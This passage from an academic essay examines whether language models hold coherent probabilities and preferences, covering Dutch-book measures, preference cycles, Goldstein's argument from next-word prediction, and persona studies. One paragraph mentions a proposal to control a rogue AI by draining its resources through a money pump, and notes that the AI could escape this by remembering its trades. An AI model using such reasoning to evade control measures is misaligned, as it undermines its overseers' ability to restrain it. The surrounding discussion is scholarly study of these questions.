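With many overlapping events, the best set of bets is harder to spot, but a linear program can find it. The researcher first lists every combination of events that could occur. For any choice of stakes, the profit in each combination is a sum of the stakes multiplied by known numbers. The program then picks the stakes that make the smallest of these profits as large as possible. In symbols, with p_i for the stated probability of event i, b_i for the stake on it (negative for bets against it), and 1_i equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, the measure is

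max over stakes with Σ|b_i| ≤ 1 of [min over outcomes of Σ b_i(1_i − p_i)].

This maximum profit equals the distance from the stated probabilities p to the nearest coherent ones, where distance means the largest change to any single probability. In the first example, the nearest coherent assignment is 0.5 and 0.5, which changes each number by 0.1. The profit can't exceed this distance because no set of bets guarantees a profit at coherent prices q, and switching from q to p improves the trader's result by at most the total stake times the largest gap between the two. With a total stake of 1, the guaranteed profit is therefore at most that gap, whichever coherent q we choose. A minimax theorem shows that the trader can always guarantee a profit equal to the distance. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, gives a short version of the proof and credits the result to earlier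 work by Schervish and colleagues and by De Bona and Finger.

In Andrews and Sarkar's experiment, for example, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges of a stock's return, and 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. The first two probabilities add up to 0.0334 less than the third. A trader who stakes a third of a dollar on each of the three events earns a third of that difference, about $0.011. Raising the first two probabilities by about 0.011 and lowering the third by the same amount makes them coherent.

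The size of a Dutch book is meaningful as long as researchers compare results with the same cap on stakes and the same events. Without a cap, the profit has no upper limit, because a trader who can win $20 can multiply every stake by a million and win $20 million. But multiplying all the stakes leaves the ratio of profit to stake the same. The choice of cap is partly a convention, and it affects what the profit measures. If each bet could have a prize of up to $1, the guaranteed profit against 0.6 and 0.6 would be 0.20, and it would correspond to the sum of the changes needed instead of the largest one.

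A yes-or-no test of coherence is also too strict for deciding whether to attribute probabilities. A model that rounds three equally likely outcomes to 0.3333 each is open to a Dutch book, and so is nearly anyone with opinions about enough logically related claims. Dragonevskiy points out that checking full coherence is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. The distance from coherence is more useful for an attribution because it measures how much we would have to misdescribe the model's probabilities to treat them as coherent.

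### Forecasts of stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models to forecast a stock's next daily return from its previous 60. They used 100 stock-date pairs from August to December 2025. They measured returns in standard deviations and split them into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1. These ranges can be combined into 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible, and each model gave a probability for every event. The researchers sent each question as a separate request, as if different users were asking. Because the logical relations between the events are known, they could measure incoherence without waiting to see how the stocks performed.

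GPT-OSS-120B, the most closely studied model, had a mean guaranteed profit of 0.0021 per dollar staked. The profit was at least 0.001 for 48 of the 100 stock-date combinations and at least 0.01 for six. Rounding to four decimal places could account for at most 0.00005 of the profit. At the other extreme, Mistral Small 3.2 had a mean profit of 0.1994, so on average at least one of its probabilities would have to change by about 0.2 to make the set coherent.

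The models differed much less in accuracy, with mean squared errors ranging from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy, since even a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow is perfectly coherent.

Questions with richer logical relations led to larger profits. When the researchers asked GPT-OSS-120B 16 questions about two stocks' joint returns in addition to the questions about each stock alone, the mean profit rose by 0.0024. Adding events can never lower the maximum profit, so some increase was possible even if the new answers were no worse. The researchers therefore compared sets of the same size, each with four events about one stock and four about both. In "linked" sets, the four joint events add up to one of the single-stock events. For example,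 the probability that stock A falls sharply should equal the sum of the probabilities that it does so while stock B is in each of its four ranges. In "dispersed" sets, the joint events don't add up to a single-stock event. The mean profit was 0.00097 higher for the linked sets, and a similar comparison across two days gave a difference of 0.0021. Both arrangements cover the same joint events overall, so the extra profit probably comes from the additional equation that the answers can violate, not from worse answers. A low score on a handful of loosely related questions is therefore weak evidence of coherence.

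Irrelevant details had a larger effect. The researchers added one of seven short notes from the person requesting the forecast, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way." Most of the notes significantly increased GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, in some cases by an order of magnitude. One of the two most harmful notes mentioned a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%, and the other expressed optimism. The first could increase incoherence because it accompanies the questions about both an event and its opposite, so a model that moves both answers towards 70% pushes their sum above 100%.

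Relevant information didn't reliably help either. Supplying a count of the past returns in each range reduced the profit, but instructions to make that count and start from it increased the profit considerably, as did a news headline about the company.

This incoherence is mostly bias rather than noise, in the terms we used for choices. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs 95% of the time, and averaging the runs made its answers only slightly more coherent.

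### One conversation or many

When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in a single request, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost disappeared. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar pattern with questions about future events, such as whether a film will score at least 95% on Rotten Tomatoes. They tested three models and recorded only whether a Dutch book was possible. Across separate chats, a Dutch book was possible more than half the time for almost every combination of model and axiom. Within one dialogue, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

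Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply elementary probability rules but lack a lasting representation shared across conversations. I think this is right, though coherence within a dialogue is partly arithmetic. If a model has already given rain 0.6 in the conversation, it only has to subtract to get 0.4 for dry weather. In another conversation it might start with 0.5 for rain and be just as coherent. Each conversation would then have its own probability function, with no single function for the network as a whole. Surveys that fit utilities to thousands of separate requests can't rely on the coherence found within a single dialogue.

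Coherence also depends on the form of the question. Dragonevskiy tested models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Their probabilities were close to coherent within one question format, but bets that combined different formats, or a claim and its negation, guaranteed profits of up to 15 cents per dollar staked. Training against a simulated trader greatly reduced this incoherence. However, part of the 7-billion-parameter model's apparent coherence came from answering most questions with near-certainty, which makes contradictions rarer without making the answers better.

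### Losses from updating

Probabilities can also conflict over time. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.6 this morning. It expects to see a forecast tonight that is equally likely to be good or bad, and it will then give rain 0.3 if the forecast is good or 0.7 if it is bad. The probability it expects to hold tonight is therefore 0.5, which doesn't match its current 0.6. An agent that updates by conditionalisation sets its new probability for rain to its old probability for rain given the forecast, so its current probability always equals the one it expects to hold later.

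David Lewis devised a Dutch book for agents with inconsistent updating plans. With this model, a trader needs three trades:

1. This morning, sell the model a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, for $60.
2. Also this morning, buy from the model a contract that pays tonight's price of that ticket, for the expected price of $50.
3. Tonight, buy the ticket back at the model's new price, $30 or $70.

The model pays out $30 or $70 on the contract and gets the same amount for the ticket. These payments cancel, so it loses $10 overall, whatever the forecast and the weather.

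Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, prove how much a trader can extract this way. Let D be the total variation distance between the current prediction and the expected future one, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If the agent's wealth must always cover the largest payments it might owe, its maximum certain loss is a fraction D/(1 + D) of its initial wealth. Here D is 0.1, so the maximum is 1/11, or about 9%. An agent with $110 loses this much in the three trades above if, in the last one, it sells the trader a second, identical ticket instead of handing back the first. It then has exactly $100, which is what it would owe on that ticket if it rained. The ticket it still holds doesn't count towards covering that payment. The maximum is zero only if the current and expected future predictions match.

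As *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* notes, Ian Hacking observed in 1967 that failing to conditionalise doesn't by itself expose an agent to a Dutch book. The trader also has to know in advance how the agent will respond to the evidence, and the agent has to price its bets accordingly. Gallow goes further and argues that Dutch-book arguments for conditionalisation are invalid. The first requirement is unusually easy to meet with a language model, since a trader with a copy of the network could show it each possible forecast and see how it responds. The second may not be met, because a model asked about rain this morning may be unable to predict its answer tonight.

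Models can also update much better when they can reason step by step or run code. Filbry and colleagues had models identify fictional proteins from a series of experiments, with all the relevant probabilities in the prompt. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' final probability for the correct protein was, on average, over 30 percentage points lower than that of an exact Bayesian calculation that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the exact calculation. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro did well only when it could run code.

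### Which failures count against utilities

None of these results affects a ranking of sure outcomes. A model can give inconsistent probabilities for stock returns and still consistently rank the fall in poverty above the money and the money above the kayak.

Gambles with stated chances are only slightly more exposed to errors in the model's probabilities. If a prompt offers a 20% chance of the fall in poverty and otherwise the kayak, the model does not have to forecast anything, but it may treat 20% as if it were 30%. If it is then indifferent between this gamble and the money, researchers will assign the money a utility of 0.2 when it should be 0.3. They can check for this by testing whether the same utilities also predict choices at other odds.

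When the model has to judge the probabilities itself, its incoherence carries over directly to the utilities, and the distance measure gives a bound on the error. For a gamble with two prizes that depends on one event, moving the event's probability to its value in the nearest coherent assignment changes the expected utility by at most the distance times the difference in utility between the prizes. At GPT-OSS-120B's average distance of 0.002, this could change only choices that were almost ties. At Mistral Small 3.2's average of 0.2, the change could be as much as a fifth of the difference in utility between the prizes. Reason and colleagues similarly point out that, in updating, a large inconsistency leaves the choice unchanged if it affects every option equally, while a small one can reverse a close decision.

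Buying both $60 tickets is a more serious problem than stating two probabilities of 0.6, because the model's preferences among gambles then conflict and no expected utility function represents them. Its ranking of sure outcomes may still be consistent. Andrews and Sarkar measured only stated probabilities, and they describe their trading profits as a measure of incoherence, not as financial returns. Their results are therefore evidence that the stated probabilities are incoherent. They are evidence against an expected utility function only if the model also acts on those probabilities.

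A model's probabilities and preferences can also each be consistent on their own but inconsistent with each other. Andrews proposes a separate test for this, in which a model divides a budget between tickets that pay out in different circumstances. Suppose tickets for rain and for dry weather pay $3 each. With $8 to spend, and rain tickets at $2 and dry ones at $1, the model buys three rain tickets and two dry ones. With $80 and the prices reversed, it buys 20 rain tickets and 30 dry ones. A utility function over combinations of the two tickets can explain both purchases. But if an extra dollar is never worth more than the one before, buying more of the expensive ticket makes sense only if the model thinks its event is more likely. The model would therefore have to think rain is more likely when making the first purchase and dry weather is more likely when making the second.

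No combination of one probability of rain and one utility function for money explains both purchases. They could both make sense if money were worth different amounts in different weather, which a looser version of the theory allows. Andrews found no published tests of this kind on language models, but he cites work by Yamin and colleagues in which models' stated probabilities didn't fully account for their decisions. A mismatch like that counts against attributing expected utility to the model, even when its probabilities pass every Dutch-book test. It doesn't show whether the probabilities or the utilities are wrong.

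## Whether next-word prediction makes incoherence unavoidable

Goldstein argues that better training can't entirely remove faults like the kayak cycle and the incoherent stock forecasts. An agent compares actions by how well it expects each to satisfy its desires, while a language model compares them by how likely each is to come next in the text. He thinks these tasks differ so much in structure that a system choosing by likelihood will always be exploitable, whatever its size. This makes him doubt that language models have beliefs and desires.

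### A cycle built from consistent rankings

The argument depends on two assumptions about an ideal model's token probabilities. One is semantic coherence, which means that the probabilities depend on a question's meaning and not its wording. For example, the probability of "yes" to "is A true?" must equal the probability of "no" to "is A not true?". Goldstein motivates this with the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can't answer "who was the first woman in space?". An ideally rational model would presumably not have this problem, and GPT-4 had it much less than GPT-3.

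Goldstein also assumes that the model is uncertain. People disagree in the text it learns from, so a good predictor spreads its probability over several answers. He expects this to hold at any scale, partly because training usually includes a penalty on extreme predictions.

For preferences, semantic coherence means that one set of weights over rankings determines all the answers. The probability of choosing the kayak over the horse is the total weight of the rankings that put the kayak higher. Goldstein's example has four rankings, given here with our three items in place of his letters.

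| Ranking, best to worst | Weight | Kayak over horse | Horse over account | Account over kayak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kayak, horse, account | 0.4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Horse, account, kayak | 0.2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Account, kayak, horse | 0.2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Account, horse, kayak | 0.2 | No | No | Yes |
| Total weight of "yes" | | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With greedy selection, the model always picks the kayak over the horse, the horse over the storage account and the storage account over the kayak. It in effect takes a majority vote among the rankings, and majority preferences can cycle, as they did on the company board of Alice, Bob and Carol.

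If the model samples each answer independently, it produces this cycle with probability 0.6³, or 21.6%, and the reverse cycle with probability 0.4³, or 6.4%. The total of 28% is barely more than the 25% expected from coin flips. The choice probabilities also satisfy the triangle condition, since 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 is less than 1. Every ranking in the mixture is transitive. This model would therefore count as having consistent but changeable preferences under the test that Regenwetter and colleagues applied to Tversky's gambles.

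Goldstein thinks sampling makes matters worse, because a model becomes open to a money pump as soon as it gives weight to two rankings. This isn't quite right, because no set of answers can form a cycle if the rankings differ only in the order of two neighbouring items, such as the kayak and the horse. A trader could still profit by repeatedly offering to swap one for the other for a cent, since the model would sometimes accept the swap whichever item it held.

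### The casino game

Goldstein's other example concerns probabilities. He imagines telling a model that it is in a casino with $1,000 and that money has no diminishing marginal utility. The model must give the price at which it would be indifferent between buying and selling a bet that pays $100 if some claim is true. Suppose claims A and B can't both be true, and the model divides its probability among three hypotheses about the right prices.

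| | Weight | Bet on A | Bet on B | Bet on "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.4 | $30 | $40 | $70 |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.3 | $10 | $20 | $30 |
| Hypothesis 3 | 0.3 | $20 | $10 | $30 |
| Most probable answer | | $30 | $40 | $30 |
| Weighted average | | $21 | $25 | $46 |

Each hypothesis is coherent. But hypotheses 2 and 3 give different probabilities for A and for B while giving the same probability for "A or B", so together they outweigh hypothesis 1 only on that bet. With greedy selection, the model buys bets on A and B for $70 in total and sells a bet on "A or B" for $30. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the model loses $40.

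A person uncertain about the chances in this way would give the weighted averages as prices, which are coherent because averaging preserves sums. A researcher can get the same prices from the model by sampling many answers to each question and taking the mean. So under Goldstein's assumptions, the incoherence comes from using the most probable answer, or a single sample, as the model's price.

However, GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts hardly varied between runs. If those runs used sampling, the model was usually too certain for Goldstein's mechanism to apply, so its incoherence had some other cause.

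### Whether token probabilities leave utilities with nothing to explain

Goldstein accepts that a system can have desires despite a few preference cycles, but he expects language models to have many cycles because they are uncertain about almost everything. He also denies that we can attribute these cycles to noise or bias, since a model's consistent and inconsistent answers both come from its token probabilities. If those probabilities explain everything the model does, a utility function seems to add nothing.

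Goldstein acknowledges that the number of cycles depends on how much the rankings disagree, and that cycles could be confined to a few outcomes if the rankings largely agree.

A deeper problem with the claim about explanation is that a utility function describes the choices much more briefly than a table of token probabilities for every pair. The table also can't predict the answer to a new question until someone runs the network on it. The model did pick the kayak because "A" had the higher probability, but we still want to know why that probability was higher.

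Goldstein replies that much can be said about where token probabilities come from and which regularities they follow. One possible regularity is that the probability of choosing an option rises with its utility. If that is the best general description of the token probabilities, the utility function is part of an explanation based on them, not a rival to it. In a footnote, Goldstein leaves open whether language models choose this way, with odds that depend on the exponential of each option's value.

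His own example is different because its three items form an evenly balanced cycle, so a Bradley-Terry model predicts 50% for every pair. If all of a model's choices looked like this, its token probabilities would explain them better than any utility function, but whether they do has to be measured.

### When scores act as utilities

A logit is the score that a network computes for a token before converting it into a probability. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* shows when logits can be interpreted as utilities. An option's logit in a given prompt has to equal its utility times a positive constant, plus an amount that is the same for every option in that prompt. The shared amount cancels when the model compares the options, so the choice probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

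If each option has the same utility in every pairing, greedy selection can't produce a cycle, because it always picks the option with the higher utility.

In Goldstein's example, the options can't have fixed logits. A probability of 0.6 corresponds to a logit gap of 0.41, so the kayak is 0.41 above the horse, and the horse is 0.41 above the storage account. If the logits were fixed, the kayak would be 0.81 above the storage account and have a 69% chance of being chosen over it. Instead, the kayak is 0.41 below the storage account and has a 40% chance. At least one item's logit must therefore depend on what the item is compared to, and the change can't be only a shift that affects both options equally.

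Fixed logits nevertheless satisfy both of Goldstein's assumptions. The earlier model chose the fall in poverty over the money at odds of 3 to 1, the money over the kayak at 2 to 1, and the fall in poverty over the kayak at 6 to 1. Sampling amounts to adding random noise to the model's utilities, so its choice probabilities come from a single set of weights over rankings. All six possible rankings have some weight, and the most probable one has only 44%, close to the 40% in Goldstein's example. Yet greedy selection always ranks the fall in poverty above the money and the money above the kayak. Sampling still produces a cycle one time in seven, but only because of the noise around this utility function.

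Goldstein is wrong that spreading probability over enough rankings guarantees a cycle. A model with fixed logits for 500 outcomes gives some probability to every possible ranking of them, but never cycles under greedy selection. Whether cycles occur depends on how that probability is distributed, which next-word prediction does not determine.

Nothing guarantees fixed logits either. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* describes the axioms of rational choice as restrictions to test rather than mechanical consequences of the architecture. The twelve models it tested were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive when choosing between investment portfolios, but their logits were not fixed, because moving an option to a different position could change its value.

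The same paper also reports training an open-source model to choose as if it had a particular utility function, with a preset degree of risk aversion, and the model's choices closely matched the target. This is a simple case, since an expected return and a standard deviation fully describe each portfolio, but it shows that a next-word predictor can learn to make its most probable answer the one with the highest utility.

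Goldstein also objects that probabilities and values combine differently. When A and B exclude each other, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities, while the value of "A or B" is a weighted average of their values. He concludes that token probabilities can't be expected values. But in a forced choice, a model assigns probabilities to the labels, and the candidates for utilities are the logits behind those probabilities. Logits can be negative, needn't sum to a fixed total and have no natural zero, so they can behave like utilities.

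He also doubts that anything like a desire stands between a model's internal states and its output. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, report evidence that something does. They had Gemma-3-27B choose which of two tasks to complete, fitted utilities to its choices, and found a direction in the network's internal activity that predicted the utilities of new tasks. They then added this direction to the activity for one task's words and subtracted it from the activity for the other's. Depending on the strength and sign of the change, the probability of choosing the first task ranged from about 1% to 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

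A representationalist would ask for this kind of experiment, and the result suggests that the network represents how good each task is and uses that representation to choose. Goldstein allows that a network could in principle develop internal utilities, but argues that its outputs would still lack the coherence of rational action. This argument depends on his claim that cycles are unavoidable.

### An ideal predictor that contradicts itself

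A theorem in Dragonevskiy's paper gives a different reason to expect incoherence. Suppose two authors write equal amounts of the training text. One always asserts some claim and the other always denies it, so each is consistent. The first writes formally 70% of the time, and the second writes casually 70% of the time. The first author therefore wrote 70% of the formal text and 30% of the casual text, so a perfect predictor gives the claim a probability of 0.7 when a question is worded formally and 0.3 when the same question is worded casually.

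A trader can sell the model a $100 ticket on the claim for $70 by asking formally, and buy one from it for $30 by asking casually. The payouts cancel, so the trader keeps $40. In general, if each author uses their usual style with probability (1 + ρ)/2, the guaranteed profit on such a pair of trades is ρ times the prize. The predictor is coherent within each style because a mixture of coherent probabilities is coherent. More data and larger networks don't help, because the predictor already matches the text perfectly.

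Dragonevskiy blames the training objective, which rewards matching the text, rather than the architecture. Style should affect a prediction of the text, because it is evidence about who is writing. But a user's choice to ask formally or casually is not evidence about whether the claim is true, so someone who wants the model's own opinion needs the same answer in both styles.

The theorem also undermines Goldstein's assumption that training for accuracy should push token probabilities towards semantic coherence. Whenever style and opinion are correlated in the training text, the most accurate predictor gives different probabilities to two wordings of the same question, so training pushes token probabilities away from coherence.

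A similar effect could produce a preference cycle even if the survey's wording never changes, because the options themselves are part of the prompt. Suppose hikers rank the kayak first, then the horse, then the storage account. Farmers rank the horse first, then the account, then the kayak, and office workers rank the account first, then the kayak, then the horse. If a choice between a kayak and a horse suggests that the speaker is a hiker, one between a horse and an account suggests a farmer, and one between an account and a kayak suggests an office worker, a perfect predictor will cycle nearly every time. These answers violate the triangle condition, so no single set of weights over rankings could produce them. The logits aren't fixed because each pairing suggests a different speaker.

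Dragonevskiy's measurements fit the theorem, though they don't test it directly. Bets across Russian yes-or-no questions and English true-or-false questions guaranteed an average profit per dollar staked of 0.15 against a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 0.02 against one with 3 billion and 0.06 against one with 7 billion. The largest model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities and people's ages, but not about the heights of mountains and the lengths of rivers, which it was less likely to have learned. On those topics, the median profit on bets that combined negations or different wordings was over 0.4.

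Changing the training objective reduced incoherence, as expected if the objective is the problem. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had an average cross-format profit of 0.12 after training on factual questions alone. Penalising it for losses to a simulated trader reduced this to 0.04 with no loss of factual accuracy. Training that rewarded accurate probabilities but left out the trader did not improve the result.

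### Reinforcement learning and reasoning before answering

Goldstein's claim that fine-tuning is irrelevant to his argument is hard to accept, because he defends the assumption of uncertainty by pointing out that models learn to match varied text. Reinforcement learning rewards good answers instead. A model that only maximised reward would put all its probability on the best answer, even if most people in the training text gave a different one.

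Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the standard version, the logit gap between two answers in the best possible model equals the original gap plus a second term, which is the difference in their rewards divided by the strength of the penalty. If each item earns the same reward in every pairing, that reward acts as a utility. In Goldstein's example, the storage account leads the kayak by 0.41, so rewarding the kayak sufficiently more than the account would end the cycle, provided the horse's reward lies between theirs.

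Whether next-word prediction makes incoherence unavoidable depends on what training rewards. Nobody trains a model to prefer, for example, kayaks to storage accounts, and the reward for an answer may vary with the rest of the prompt. But training can improve coherence even when that isn't its goal. Andrews cites work by Chandak and colleagues in which rewarding a model for accurate forecasts also reduced the inconsistencies that a trader could exploit.

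Reasoning before answering affects the argument more directly, because a model can write out the calculation that Goldstein says it can't do through its token probabilities. In the casino game, it could list the three hypotheses, average them and write $21, $25 and $46. Each of these numbers would then be the most likely continuation of the text before it. Once the text contains the expected values, choosing the most likely next word gives the same answer as choosing by expected value.

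Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, compared models with and without this kind of reasoning on tests of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Reasoning raised compliance across several model families. With reasoning, Qwen3-4B switched sharply from a sure sum to a gamble at about the point where the gamble's expected value exceeded the sure sum, although nobody had told it to maximise expected value. Its final answers to these questions show very little of the uncertainty that Goldstein's argument depends on.

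Sums of money are easy to compare because there is an obvious quantity to calculate. But two chains of reasoning comparing a kayak with a horse could reach different conclusions, which would only move the uncertainty from the answer to the reasoning.

Reasoning also didn't make Qwen3-4B's preferences stable across contexts. It almost never gambled when prompted to feel fear, but took some gambles with a lower expected value than the sure sum when prompted to feel anger. Its compliance with the axioms fell only modestly under such prompts. The model looks more like several fairly coherent choosers than one incoherent one. Dragonevskiy's perfect predictor behaves the same way.

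### The model, the conversation or the character

Goldstein considers the reply that each conversation has its own agent, rather than the model being the agent. If the model can see its earlier answers, it can in principle be coherent within a conversation. After choosing the kayak over the horse and the horse over the account, it can infer that it should choose the kayak over the account. This would also limit his proposal to control a rogue AI by draining its resources with a money pump, since the AI could escape by remembering its trades.

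The resulting preferences may depend on the order of the questions, even if the answers within each conversation are coherent. Suppose the model in Goldstein's example treats each of its answers as evidence about which of the four rankings it is expressing. If it first compares the kayak with the horse, it picks the kayak, which leaves two rankings. It then picks the horse over the account, so the kayak ends up at the top. If it first compares the account with the kayak, it picks the account, which leaves three rankings. Two of them put the horse above the kayak, so the model picks the horse next and the kayak ends up at the bottom.

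Goldstein compares such an agent to a resolute chooser, who sticks to earlier choices. He leaves open whether the agent's first answers created coherent desires or hide incoherent ones.

Others have independent reasons for locating the agent in the conversation. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to "quasi-agents" bound to conversation threads, not to abstract models or pieces of hardware. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, point out that a single conversation may run on servers in several cities, while one server handles many conversations at once. They add that a network carries much more from one word to the next than the transcript, because it stores and reuses internal activity from every earlier position.

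One conversation can contain more than one character. Beckmann and Butlin discuss "Aura", a persona that claims to be conscious and that users can bring out by gradually steering a conversation towards the model's own experience. After such a conversation, Qwen 3 32B called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten replies to "who are you?". Beckmann and Butlin then shifted the stored activity from its earlier turns towards that of a normal assistant, without changing the transcript, and the model called itself a "language model" all ten times. They think the mind might be the stretch of a conversation in which one persona is active, or the mechanisms in the network that produce that persona wherever it appears. According to Keeling and Street (2026), the philosopher Jonathan Birch instead regards characters as projections in the user's mind, because several models may be involved in simulating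 one character in a single conversation.

A survey of thousands of separate prompts can establish different things depending on whether the agent is the model or the conversation. If the agent is the model, the prompts are the right evidence, but every preference cycle and every preference that changes with the wording counts against the model's coherence. If the agent is the conversation, a cycle across three prompts is no more irrational than a disagreement among three people, but each agent has made only one choice, which is too little to test its coherence.

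We can learn more than this from the survey. All the conversations are in the same state before the question arrives, so we can treat the answers as showing what a single new conversation would have chosen if its first question had been any one of thousands. Lewis counts facts of this kind among the facts about Karl, so an interpreter can use them. But then the cycles are also among the dispositions that this single conversation has at the start. Someone who excuses the cycles by treating each conversation as a separate agent therefore can't also treat the survey as revealing one agent's ranking.

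Copying a conversation and asking each copy a different question would be better than asking all the questions in one conversation, where later answers depend on earlier ones. The copies share a history, so they plausibly begin with the same preferences, and one copy's answer can't affect another's.

Characters that reappear across conversations suit surveys better, provided that the same character answers every prompt. Andrews recommends giving the model one role for each batch of questions and testing coherence only within that role. Gilg and colleagues fitted separate utilities for seven personas. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the default assistant's, so a single utility function fitted to both personas would not describe either one.

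The personas aren't entirely separate, though. The direction Gilg and colleagues found in the assistant also influenced the choices of the six other personas, and it was a better predictor of the evil persona's utilities than the assistant's utilities were. The network seems to reuse some of the same machinery to represent each persona's preferences, but Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of an underlying set of preferences that all the personas share.

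A survey without a persona prompt therefore supports a claim about the default assistant, and that claim may not hold once a conversation has drifted towards another persona, such as Aura. A fixed role does not guarantee coherence either. Andrews cites a study by Wen in which telling models to answer as a specialist, such as an economist or a biotechnology expert, made their spending choices substantially less consistent with any utility function.

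## How coherent language models' stated choices are

Researchers who tested language models' stated choices in 2025 and 2026 disagreed about how coherent they are. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that large models have coherent preferences. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) use options from the same list of outcomes but conclude that even the most capable models are significantly incoherent. To compare these results, we need to know which coherence condition each study tested and how a chooser with a consistent ranking but slightly noisy answers would have scored.

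### How often choices form cycles

Mazeika and colleagues sampled triples of outcomes and found that cycles became much rarer as models' scores rose on MMLU, a test of general knowledge they use as a measure of capability. The rate was below 1% for the largest models. Coin flips would give 25%, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles.

Coin flipping is an easy standard to beat. A better comparison is a chooser that has a fixed ranking but gets each pair wrong independently with probability e. Among three options, it produces a cycle if it gets only the comparison between best and worst wrong, or if it gets only that one right. These cases have probabilities e(1 − e)² and e²(1 − e), which add up to e(1 − e). So a chooser that gets about 1% of pairs wrong would produce cycles in about 1% of triples without having any cyclic preferences.

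The exact rate is hard to interpret because Mazeika and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the counting procedure, but that appendix covers only robustness checks. How they handled untested pairs matters, for example. If they tested about a tenth of all pairs, as a later study with the same set-up did, only about one random triple in a thousand would have answers for all three of its pairs. They may have asked about the missing pairs. But their fitting procedure also has an optional last step that fills in confident predictions for untested pairs. Predictions from a single ranking can't form a cycle, so counting them would make cycles look rarer.

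How researchers handle option order also affects how coherent a model's choices appear. If the model picks "A" whichever option has that label, pooling the two orders produces a tie. A tie can't be part of a cycle of strict preferences unless the researchers break it at random.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports transitivity scores for twelve models choosing between investment portfolios. Four models scored a perfect 1, and the lowest score was 0.857, for Claude 4.5 Haiku. The researchers label three portfolios a, b and c, and they use the triple only if the model prefers a to b and b to c, or has both preferences the other way round. The score is the share of these triples in which the choice between a and c agrees with the other two, so random answers would score 0.5. Because the score leaves out the other triples, subtracting it from 1 doesn't give the share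 of all triples that are cycles.

Cyclical triples always qualify for this test. If the labels were random, only a third of the transitive triples would qualify, those in which b ranks in the middle. Claude 4.5 Haiku's score would then correspond to cycles in about 5% of all triples. If every triple qualified, it would correspond to 14%. Both rates are higher than the one Mazeika and colleagues found for their largest models, though most of the twelve models did much better than Haiku.

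### Whether better versions win more often

Ajayi and colleagues object that a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed list of choices. They want to know whether a model's preferences extend sensibly to new cases. Following the philosopher Caspar Hare, they argue that someone who prefers A to B should, except in unusual cases, also prefer an improved version of A to B.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 take outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and write three worse and three better versions of each by varying one property, which produced seven-step ladders. One about a recession might run from a deep slump to a barely noticeable slowdown. GPT-5.5 then checked the ladders in several ways, including by ranking the steps, and the researchers kept 100 of the 146. Only nine of the 146 clearly varied a single property at every step, and the researchers kept most of those for which this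 check was inconclusive. This is a limited problem because the test only requires the model being tested to rank the steps in the intended order.

Each model compared every step with the same 30 outcomes from outside the ladder, ten times in each option order. This gives 100 × 30 = 3,000 curves per model, each with seven win rates. A curve is strictly monotonic, in the paper's terms, if the win rate never falls from one step to the next.

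On average, 59.5% of curves passed across 16 configurations. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, at 80.1%. GLM-4.5 Base, which has only been through pre-training, had the lowest, at 10.1%, and excluding it raises the average to 62.8%. If the six steps in a curve were independent, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean that the win rate fell at about one step in twelve.

The models did far better when they compared two steps of the same ladder directly, picking the better version 97.3% of the time. An outcome's position on the ladder also helped predict whether the models would choose it. Ajayi and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 80% of the pairings and tested it on the rest. Given one trial that the ladder outcome won and one that it lost, the regression assigned a higher probability of winning to the trial it won 91.8% of the time, compared with 66.4% when the researchers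 shuffled the step numbers. So the models clearly respond to the property that varies along the ladder, even though about 40% of the curves fall at some point.

A model can violate strict monotonicity without having cyclic preferences. Ajayi and colleagues describe an intransitive model as one that prefers A to B and A+ to A, but B to A+. This requires the win rate against B to fall from above 50% for A to below 50% for A+. Strict monotonicity also fails if the win rate falls only from 90% to 85%, although the model still prefers both A and A+ to B. If the model usually picks A+ over A, this smaller fall violates strong stochastic transitivity but not weak stochastic transitivity.

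The direct comparisons limit how far a consistent chooser's win rate can fall. If a model picks A+ over A 97% of the time, and its answers come from any mixture of consistent rankings, then by the triangle condition A+'s true win rate against B can be at most three percentage points lower than A's. Larger falls would be good evidence of incoherence. But with only twenty answers per pairing, the smallest observable fall is five points, so we need to know how many of the observed falls come from sampling error.

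### What a coherent chooser would score

Strict monotonicity is hard to satisfy when the true win rates are close together. If all seven are equal and the noisy estimates never tie, each of the 7! possible orders is equally likely, so the curve passes once in 5,040 times. With twenty independent answers per step and true win rates of 50%, ties raise this to about once in 560. Even if the higher of two steps has a true win rate of 55% and the lower 50%, the higher step will score worse nearly a third of the time with twenty answers each.

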